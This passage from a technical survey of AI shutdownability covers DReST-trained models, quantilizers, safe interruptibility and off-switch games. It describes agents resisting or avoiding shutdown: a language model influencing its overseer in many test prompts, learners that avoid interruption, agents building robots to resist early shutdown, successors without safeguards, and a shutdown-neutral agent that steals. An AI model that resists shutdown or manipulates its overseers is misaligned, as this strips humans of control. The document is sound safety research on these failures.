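| Language model, ordinary reward | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST gridworld agents were more useful than the ordinary agents. With PPO, the DReST agents had this advantage only in new worlds. In the training worlds, they scored 0.886 and the ordinary agents scored 0.947. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice protected the DReST agents from overfitting.

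On the 1,000 test prompts, the ordinary language model always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model did so 436 times. The other 564 times, it did not press the button and took the smaller coin, which was the best it could do in the shorter time.

Cullen and colleagues calculate neutrality for each prompt before averaging, which distinguishes a model that randomizes from one that gives a fixed answer to each prompt. Both could produce the 436–564 split, but fixed answers would score 0. A score of 0.966 corresponds to odds of about 39 to 61 on every prompt.

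### The overseer test

Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut them down. In the example prompt, leaving the overseer alone gives a 0.9 chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 0.1 chance of late shutdown with 46. Influencing the overseer gives a 0.25 chance of early shutdown with 8 coins and a 0.75 chance of late shutdown with 30. Influencing the overseer therefore yields slightly more coins on average, 24.5 against 23.5, but fewer coins whether shutdown comes early or late. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent.

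The drop shows that DReST training changed the model's behaviour on a kind of choice that was absent from its training, but not that the model is neutral in Thornley's sense. A neutral agent would never influence the overseer in this example, because doing so is worse no matter when shutdown occurs. The trained model still interferes with its overseer in nearly half of cases, so it is not shutdownable.

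A rate of 47 per cent is about what a coin toss would give, since a fair coin tossed 100 times usually lands heads between 40 and 60 times. The model may simply have learned to divide its answers between the two leading options. Changing the numbers so that influencing the overseer yields more at both lengths could test this. A neutral agent would then always influence the overseer, while a model that divides its answers out of habit would still do so about half the time.

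The prompt's wording may also have widened the gap, because the ordinary model had learned to maximize expected value and the prompt describes influence as the option that does so. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of Neutrality+ to future work.

### Why temperature matters

Cullen and colleagues trained the language model at temperature 1, where the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures exaggerate any difference between them. Suppose a single token decides the answer and the model gives the shorter length a probability of 0.564 on some prompt:

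| Temperature | Chance of the shorter length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 93% |
| 0 | 100% |

At temperature 0, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. By the behavioural definition, it then prefers one length to the other, so it no longer satisfies POST, which Thornley's derivation assumes. The trained network is unchanged and might still accept shutdown, but a developer would need separate evidence for that. On the overseer prompts, a probability of influence just below one half would become 0 and one just above it would become 1, so the overall rate of influence could rise or fall substantially.

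Sampling at temperature 1 creates the opposite difficulty. The derivation needs the agent to choose randomly between lengths that are certain but deterministically between lotteries, and an ordinary sampler gives every option some probability. Strictly, such a model has no preferences. Cullen and colleagues count a probability extremely close to 1 as a preference, which is sensible but makes the conclusion approximate. A developer therefore has to show that, at the temperature used in deployment, the model divides its choices between lengths that are certain and almost never resists shutdown when the length is uncertain.

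### Lost performance

Thorstad objects that longer lives are often worth having, because an agent can use the extra time to do good. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always collects 4, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 3. If the long-run coin is worth 100, they average 100 and 51. Both agents have a usefulness score of 1, since the score counts only what was available at the chosen length. The loss in coins has no upper limit, though with two lengths an agent that chooses evenly always averages at least half of what the best policy would collect.

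Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They reply that agents in the world face lotteries, where Neutrality+ lets them invest and pursue goals without choosing at random. This answers the objection as it applies to gridworlds, but Thorstad has another version of it. Someone might argue that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. They would be ignoring how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as a neutral agent ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown.

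Thornley gives an example with the same structure. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of that is 0.99 if it works and 0.01 if it steals. Working therefore earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

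Thornley accepts that this is a drawback and offers two replies. The first is that the agent isn't making the tax-dodger's mistake, because the tax-dodger prefers to stay out of jail, while the agent has no preference for a longer life. The second is that the agent allows shutdown, so people can stop it and retrain it to give theft a lower utility. The first reply defends the agent's consistency, but the user is still $97 worse off on average. The second works for mistakes that people notice and can tolerate happening once.

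Hudson, whose corrigibility transformation is described earlier, objects that such an agent gives too much weight to very unlikely survival. Suppose the agent in the investment example above has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching the second step. Waiting for the $3 is then worth 3 cents on average, while taking the $1 now is worth $1. With equal exchange rates, the agent still waits, because its score doesn't include the 1 per cent probability.

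Thornley's framework allows a partial repair. Training can set the exchange rates so that the agent acts as if late shutdown had any chosen probability. With weights of 0.99 for the short length and 0.01 for the long one, taking the money now scores 1 and waiting scores 0.03. But training fixes these weights in advance. If the agent later learns that its operators plan to shut it down tomorrow, the weights won't change unless this news completely rules out some lengths.

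### Does random choice reveal a lack of preference?

An agent may choose at random for reasons other than lacking a preference. At temperature 1, the softmax agent from the section on ties picks an outcome worth 10 over one worth 9 about 73 per cent of the time, so by the behavioural definition it lacks a preference between them. Suppose it can then choose between an even chance of each outcome and a 90 per cent chance of the better one, otherwise the worse one, with 0.1 deducted either way. These options are worth 9.5 and 9.8, and it chooses the second 57 per cent of the time. An agent that was neutral between the outcomes would never give up 0.1 to improve its odds of getting the better one.

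Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for behaviour, so the definition can't be wrong. Cullen and colleagues add that it matches ordinary usage. If a person chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, it is natural to say that they have no preference, since otherwise they would be deliberately choosing the worse option the other 30 per cent of the time. The softmax agent shows that the real dispute is about the second step of the derivation, because choosing at random between two results doesn't logically imply a refusal to give something up for better odds of one of them.

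Thornley defends that step by arguing that training will produce the refusal. If a coffee-fetching agent picks at random between two identical cups, its user doesn't mind which cup arrives. The user would mind if the agent bribed the barista to hand over the right-hand one, so developers would train the agent not to. This is plausible when the agent randomizes because the user doesn't care about the outcome. But DReST makes the agent randomize between lengths even when the user would much prefer the longer one, so ordinary training on the user's wishes could instead reward the agent for steering toward the longer length.

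Improving one option helps to show whether an agent chooses randomly because of noise or because it robustly lacks a preference. A softmax agent becomes more likely to choose the improved option, whereas a POST agent doesn't start reliably choosing either option, however large the improvement. The DReST language model gives some evidence of the second pattern, because its choices stayed close to even across test prompts with different coin values. Those values ranged only from 30 to 55, so larger differences are untested.

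### Do incomplete preferences last?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that rational preferences must be complete, because agents with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off than they needed to be. Suppose a POST agent chooses at random between a long life with 4 coins and a short life with 2. If it picks the short life, it may then swap it for a long life with 3 coins, and it again chooses at random. With even odds each time, it ends up with the long life with 3 coins a quarter of the time, although it could have had a long life with 4. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself, and begin to care how long it runs.

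Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and keep to it, for example by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson argues against such resolute choice as a standard of rationality, but Thornley asks only whether developers can train agents to behave this way.

However, once the agent has turned down the long life with 4 coins, the plan requires it to always choose the short life over the long one with 3. By the behavioural definition, that is a preference between different lengths, which POST forbids. Thornley has a stronger defence in Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it has complete preferences between lotteries with the same support, so this sequence of trades can't arise if all the agent's real choices are between such lotteries.

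A different problem with sequences remains. In an example that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent is about to learn whether its prospects are good or bad. If they are bad, it earns nothing more but runs until late. If they are good, it will probably shut down early, but otherwise it earns an extra $3. Before it finds out, it can build a robot that will resist early shutdown only if the prospects are good. The odds and the average earnings at each length are:

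| | Early shutdown | Late, nothing extra | Late, extra $3 | Average if early | Average if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $2 | $3.33 |

The robot raises the probability of a profit given a late shutdown, so a neutral agent builds it if it is free. With equal exchange rates, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, so it wouldn't build it at $1, the price Thornley gives for a more realistic case.

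After learning that its prospects are good, the agent would no longer give up anything to resist, so the danger is limited to commitments it makes beforehand. Thornley suggests ensuring that the agent would have to give up a lot to make them. A neutral agent also won't spend extra on secrecy. It would build the robot openly if that were slightly cheaper, even if openness made immediate shutdown almost certain, and this gives people a chance to stop it. If the cheapest method happens to be hidden, Thornley expects the agent mainly to commit to shutting itself down immediately unless it receives the very best news, and to gain little from also resisting in the remaining cases.

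## Limiting harm by staying close to trusted behaviour

A neutral agent can still do harm if its utility function leaves something out, as when it steals because stealing yields slightly more utility. Another approach restricts how far the agent may depart from behaviour that people already trust, such as the actions of a careful human operator. This limits such harm without anyone having to describe it. The restriction applies to the probabilities of the agent's actions, so the agent often has to choose at random to stay within it.

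### Quantilizers

Taylor proposed the quantilizer, the best-known method of this kind. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked.

Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted person takes action a, and q the fraction that the agent keeps. The agent starts with the action it values most and works down the ranking, giving each action the probability D(a)/q until the probabilities add up to 1. The last action it reaches gets whatever is left over. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the resulting guarantee. If Q(a) is the agent's probability of taking a, and C(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

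Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, so

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a).

The agent's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted person's, and this holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. Setting C to 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise turns this into a bound on probability. With q = 0.01, if the person would cause a disaster one time in a million, the agent would cause it at most one time in ten thousand.

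The same calculation applies to shutdown. If the trusted person would ignore a forced request with probability e, the quantilizer ignores it with probability at most e/q, and the floor of −eL from the section on approximate guarantees becomes −eL/q. If the person never ignores a request, neither does the quantilizer. The bound also applies to building other agents. As MIRI's announcement points out, an agent designed only to reach a good enough result might do so by building a maximizer. A quantilizer does this at most 1/q times as often as the trusted person would.

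A maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action, has no such bound. Suppose the person chooses evenly among a million actions, and the one that scores highest is a disaster. The maximizer takes it every time, which is a million times as often as the person. The quantilizer chooses evenly among the top 10,000 actions, so it takes the disastrous one with probability 1 in 10,000. Carey notes that when actions form a continuum, each has probability zero under D, so any agent that always picks a single action can do unlimited damage. This includes an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations.

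The random draw is therefore essential, unless the person already takes the top action with probability at least q. But it doesn't make the agent safe by itself, because the safety comes from the trusted distribution. According to Turner and Tadepalli, for example, quantilizing from a uniform distribution over outcomes is one of the rules that tend to avoid shutdown.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility among all strategies that keep each action's probability within D(a)/q. It puts as much probability as the limit allows on the best action, then on the next best, and so on. The designer can rank tied actions in any order without affecting the bound.

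### Repeated decisions

Each decision adds to the risk. If the agent makes 10,000 independent decisions with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one, compared with 1 per cent for the trusted person over the same number of decisions.

Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and the person takes each with probability 0.01, so they complete the plan one time in a million. If those steps score highest, a quantilizer that samples separately at each step with q = 0.01 takes all three with certainty. The guarantee for T steps allows expected harm up to (1/q)ᵀ times the person's, which here is a factor of a million.

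The designer can avoid this by ranking whole policies instead of single actions. The agent then draws one policy from the top hundredth at the start and follows it throughout. This mixed policy completes the harmful plan with probability at most one in ten thousand. But the agent has to compare complete plans. If it must choose step by step, it needs q = 0.63 at each step to keep the overall factor to 100 over ten steps, which is not much more selective than copying the person.

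### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from.

One source of trusted behaviour is a language model trained on human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a model how a good and capable person would do a task, sampling several answers and returning the best. The paper treats this as a simple way to build a quantilizer, and the method has a similar bound. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n samples, so the probability of returning it is at most n times the probability the model gives it. Returning the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but takes 100 times as much computation as generating a single answer.

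This bound is relative to the model, which may behave worse than the people it learned from. If people would suggest a disastrous plan one time in a million and the model does so one time in a thousand, the chance that the best of 100 answers is disastrous can be as high as one in ten. The main risk described in the post is that the model may sometimes imitate a deceptive AI that is posing as a capable person. Such answers could score very well, so choosing the best from a larger number of answers makes a deceptive one more likely to be chosen.

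When there is no human behaviour to copy, a designer might use a uniform distribution and hope that bad options are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If ten states qualify and one is corrupt, the agent has a one in ten chance of ending up in the corrupt state. A maximizer would always choose the corrupt state if it had the highest observed reward. The random method needs many more good states than corrupt ones, and an environment where exploring everything is safe.

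### Hidden benefits and an experimental test

The proof assumes that the cost is never negative. In Carey's terms, the true value of an action is its explicit reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

average explicit reward − k/q.

Hidden benefits weaken this guarantee because they can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of the person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average is 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and cause a harm of 1,000 every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or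 full optimization.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In *Video Pinball*, for example, an agent can run up its score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. The quantilizers achieved higher true rewards than the optimizing agents on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only at making a one-legged robot hop, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

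These results provide little evidence about the theorem. Only *Video Pinball* had hidden rewards that met the theorem's condition. In the hopping task, the trained agents took the average of the movements their networks predicted instead of sampling from them. An average can be something no demonstrator would do. For example, if half of drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, an agent that averages their steering drives into it.

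### Learning from a demonstrator

A quantilizer needs its trusted distribution in advance. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that learns the distribution while it acts, in a world that never resets. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities each time it sees the demonstrator choose. At each step, it does the following:

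1. It selects the most probable models. A parameter α controls how many, and a smaller α admits more.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives "send" and "wait" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator sends with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1.

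As long as the true model is among those selected, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The imitator can also ask the demonstrator to act, and the demonstrator might choose the same action. If the imitator asks with probability θ, each action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. So if the demonstrator never refuses a shutdown request, the imitator never does either.

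Over many steps these factors multiply, so the guarantee depends on how quickly the imitator stops asking. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the probability the imitator initially gave to the true model. They then bound the probability of a bad event in the first t steps. If the demonstrator would cause it with a very small probability p, the imitator's probability is at most roughly

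t² s / (log 1/p)³,

plus at most α/w for the possibility that the true model drops out of the selection.

The first term goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, s is about 5 × 10¹¹. Even for a single step, the first term is below 1 only if p is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and the second term adds 1 per cent. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, but it doesn't certify any realistic level of risk.

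The method did far better in a small simulation. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients, who liked variety and would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The imitator had to randomize because the demonstrator did. Always recommending the most likely kind of restaurant would soon have driven clients away.

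If every model of the demonstrator is deterministic, the imitator doesn't need to randomise. When the selected models agree, it takes their action with probability 1. When they disagree, every action has probability 0 under at least one of them, so the imitator always asks the demonstrator.

The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be on the list of models, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it, so the theorem no longer applies if operators treat the imitator's refusals differently from a person's.

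### Handing control to a mentor

An imitator doesn't aim to outperform its demonstrator. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead maximizes reward most of the time and hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations. It is based on AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is very large. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

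A mentor takes over in two cases:

- *Safety trigger.* If the agent's best achievable expected value is −1 or lower, any mentor chooses the next action.
- *Random trigger.* At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent draws a mentor at random and follows it for a number of steps that grows slowly with t.

The safety trigger works because an agent that considers every computable environment can't rule out that a new kind of event will be followed by −L forever. If the agent assigns this probability p, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is a million, p only has to be about two in a million.

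Corollary 6 turns this into a guarantee about any event E that a program can recognize from the agent's history, such as "the agent has just sent a command that disables its off-switch". Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. There is a constant C such that if the optimizing part of the agent makes E happen for the nth time, then

n log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C).

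If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the inequality fails for n = 1, so the agent never causes E before a mentor has.

This guarantee doesn't require randomization, since the safety trigger is deterministic and the result holds however the agent breaks ties between optimal actions. A mentor that acts randomly can weaken the guarantee, because n increases each time a mentor causes E. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the optimizing part can't cause E until E has happened 36 times. A mentor that accidentally causes E once in a thousand steps would reach that count after about 36,000 steps of control.

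The random trigger exists so that the agent learns from its mentors. It gives a mentor some chance of taking over in any situation, including those a fixed timetable could miss because they arise only between scheduled sessions. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The proportion of time that mentors are in control falls towards zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random trigger alone leaves them in control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million, and 4 per cent around step one trillion.

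Safety also trades off against independence. If K(E) + C is 100, L must be about 10³⁰. The expected number of steps at which the safety trigger fires has a finite bound proportional to L, so the agent eventually works mostly alone, but with L this large the bound allows that to take an astronomically long time.

Ebtekar and Cohen list further limitations. The agent isn't computable, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. It may also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. They compare the design to causal approaches to corrigibility, because the agent usually plans as if it would never hand over control. They expect their design to be more robust than those approaches, because the agent's own loss of confidence triggers the handover.

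In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its overall probability of avoiding catastrophe, and it can ask a mentor what to do. The aim is for the agent's overall probability to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the rate of asking goes to zero.

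The probability of avoiding catastrophe is a product over all steps, so small shortfalls compound. An agent that falls short of a perfect mentor by 1 per cent at each step avoids catastrophe over 10,000 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The total shortfall therefore has to become small, not just the average per step. The agent gains nothing by randomizing between actions whose payoffs it knows, since an average of payoffs can't exceed the best one. Randomizing can still help it learn, for instance in deciding when to ask the mentor.

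### Interrupting an agent while it learns

A mentor who takes over also changes what the agent experiences, and so what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors because trips outside often end without a reward.

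Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can also bias the robot, which would then see only trips on dry days and might overrate going out. Utility indifference has the same flaw when it is based only on the cases where nobody presses the button.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When an interruption takes effect, the agent follows a policy the designer supplies, such as stopping or walking back inside. The goal is for the agent to learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

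Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. In their example, an agent in one state can stay there for a reward of 0.9 or move to a second state for a reward of 1. In the second state it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75.

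Two standard algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, by moving it towards a target after each step:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best available next action even if an interruption forces a different one, so it learns that moving is worth 2. Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. The Sarsa agent learns to avoid interruption even though its reward has no term for interruption.

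A small change fixes Sarsa. The agent samples the next action a′ used in the update from its own policy, whether or not it takes that action. This resembles decoupled approval, where the action that receives feedback is separate from the one the agent carries out. Q-learning doesn't need this sample because its target uses the maximum value over next actions.

### Why some interruptions must fail

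Both results require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, because it can't learn the value of something it has stopped doing. Interruptions can block this exploration. If an interruption takes effect every time the agent reaches the second state, the agent never earns the second reward of 1. If its initial estimate for the action that earns this reward was 0, even a Q-learning agent will assign the second state a low value and avoid it.

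Orseau and Armstrong therefore withhold some interruptions at random. Each one takes effect with probability at most θ, which rises towards 1 over time. Meanwhile the agent explores with a probability ε that falls towards 0. On the nth visit to a state with m actions, they propose

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. The agent then tries any given action with probability at least

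ε(1 − θ)/m = cc′/(mn).

The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ both fell as fast as 1/n, this lower bound would fall as 1/n². The sum of 1/n² is finite, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

These withheld interruptions conflict with obedience. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ isn't the probability that a person presses the button. It applies after the press, so the system deliberately ignores some requests. They also offer a schedule based on the total number of steps t, with θ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the share of requests that each schedule ignores is:

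| Visits n, or steps t | Schedule based on visits | Schedule based on steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 7% |

A smaller c′ makes ignored requests rarer but slows learning in the states where interruptions happen. Setting it to 0 makes every request take effect, but the proof no longer guarantees that the agent learns the right values in those states. A designer can train the agent with some requests ignored where that is harmless, then stop the learning and make every request take effect. Orseau and Armstrong note that one can interrupt a finished policy without this problem, and they designed the schedule for agents that keep learning.

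### What the state may include

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the current state alone determines the chance of an interruption and the behaviour it forces, so the state has to include any stop signal an operator sends. An operator who interrupts the agent on every third visit to a room would violate this second assumption unless the state included a count of visits. Orseau and Armstrong say that the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs and that most of their results don't need it, because interruptions affect the agent's policy and not the environment.

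The Markov assumption is harder to relax. If operators lock a door for an hour after each interruption, the state must record that the door is locked. A Q-learning agent then learns that a locked door reduces future reward, and it may avoid whatever leads to one, including interruptions. The theorem rules out only the bias from forced actions, so the agent still treats other consequences of an interruption as part of the task.

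Nor does the theorem break the tie between leaving the button alone and disabling it when disabling it costs nothing.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether policy-search methods, such as policy-gradient learning, can easily be made safe to interrupt. This gap matters for language models, which developers often train with such methods. Scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m., may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for them instead of acting as if they will never come.

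## Allowing for other players, predictors and lost memory

Orseau and Armstrong's agents learn as if nobody would ever interrupt them again, so they learn nothing about people's preferences from an interruption. In a rival approach, the agent treats a person's decision to stop it as evidence of what that person wants. The person is then a second player in a game, so the usual argument for deterministic policies needs rechecking.

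### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

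Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability r, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − r) × 10 − 0.4 × r × 10 = 6 − 10r.

Waiting is therefore better until r reaches 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options when the human never errs. In that case, waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

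The size of the advantage matters for a robot that chooses noisily. The last column below applies the softmax rule from the section on ties, at temperature 1, to the choice between waiting and acting:

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Advantage over acting | Chance of bypassing the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
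| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 73% |

If the robot is certain that the plan is good and the human never errs, waiting and acting are both worth 10, so an optimal robot may bypass the switch with any probability. Any chance of human error makes bypassing strictly better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that a small penalty for asking has the same effect.

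The robot has a reason to wait only if the human's choice is related to the plan's value. If the human approved every plan with the same probability p, waiting would be worth 2p, which is never more than acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a human to being struck by lightning.

The robot gains nothing by mixing its options, because each has a fixed value for any given rule that the human follows.

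### Confidence and deference

A robot that learns more about the human has less reason to wait. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple rule for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the human chooses by softmax with temperature β, the robot waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When the mean is 2 and the variance is 96, as in the example above, the robot waits for any human whose β is at most 24. If further evidence cuts the variance to 8 without changing the mean, the limit on β falls to 2.

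Sometimes this is what a designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot may be confident and wrong. Making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants gives it a stronger reason to wait. In their simulations, though, this lowered the value the robot produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

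*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues. When people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that follows their instructions can produce less value for them than one that infers what they want and acts on it.

### When the human's answer is unreliable

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model an error-prone human as a rational player with a random goal. The human maximizes the true utility with some probability and otherwise maximizes its opposite. This covers every kind of error because the human has only two options and can err only by choosing the worse one.

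The two kinds of error can have different rates. If the human blocks good plans with probability b and approves bad ones with probability c, waiting in the running example is worth

6(1 − b) − 4c.

A human who blocks a third of good plans but never approves a bad one makes waiting worth 4. A human who approves everything makes it worth 2, the same as acting. (Wängberg and colleagues' main theorem misprints the term for bad plans, but the proof has it right.)

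The robot doesn't need to randomize even when the human has the opposite goal, which makes the game zero-sum. The human answers only after seeing the proposal, and the answer depends on the human's goal and the plan, not on how likely the robot was to propose it. The robot's three options therefore still have fixed values. Players in zero-sum games often need to randomize, but conflict makes randomizing useful only when the opponent's choice depends on what they expect the player to do.

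In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human first sends the robot examples of their preferences, and the robot uses these to estimate the human's utility. Benavoli and colleagues define equilibrium only for deterministic strategies and represent the human's randomness as noise terms, much like the private coin added to Carey and Everitt's model. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, robots that tracked their uncertainty deferred, but a robot that kept only its best estimate never did.

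Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person may look irrational without making any mistake. Someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may pick at random and choose differently next time. A robot that assumes people can rank all their options will mistake this for error and so have less reason to defer to them.

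*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two broader objections. One is that even a good learner may receive a misleading signal. In Neth's example, an assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Suppose the assistant mishears her answer with probability r. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41r, so booking at once is better if r is above about 1.2 per cent.

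Neth's other objection is that the robot may not value learning. The argument for waiting resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that lack precise probabilities, prefer to avoid free information. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth argues that any such probability, however small, creates situations in which an expected-utility maximizer should refuse free information. This doesn't show that such situations are common, but it means the off-switch theorem can't guarantee deference for every agent.

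Both objections concern what the robot learns from the human. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose reward function is wrong in a way that no answer from the human can correct. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal odds, depending on a fact that only the human knows, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot scores the risky action as 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, and ignores a later instruction to shut down. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, enough to make the expected result negative no matter what instructions the human gives.

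If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can get an average of 0.9, provided the robot can't avoid the states where the command works. Carey also considers making the robot exactly indifferent to shutdown and having it defer to the human whenever its options tie. The robot would then defer wherever it could be shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

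### Players who know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption but keeps a single shared payoff. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

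| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

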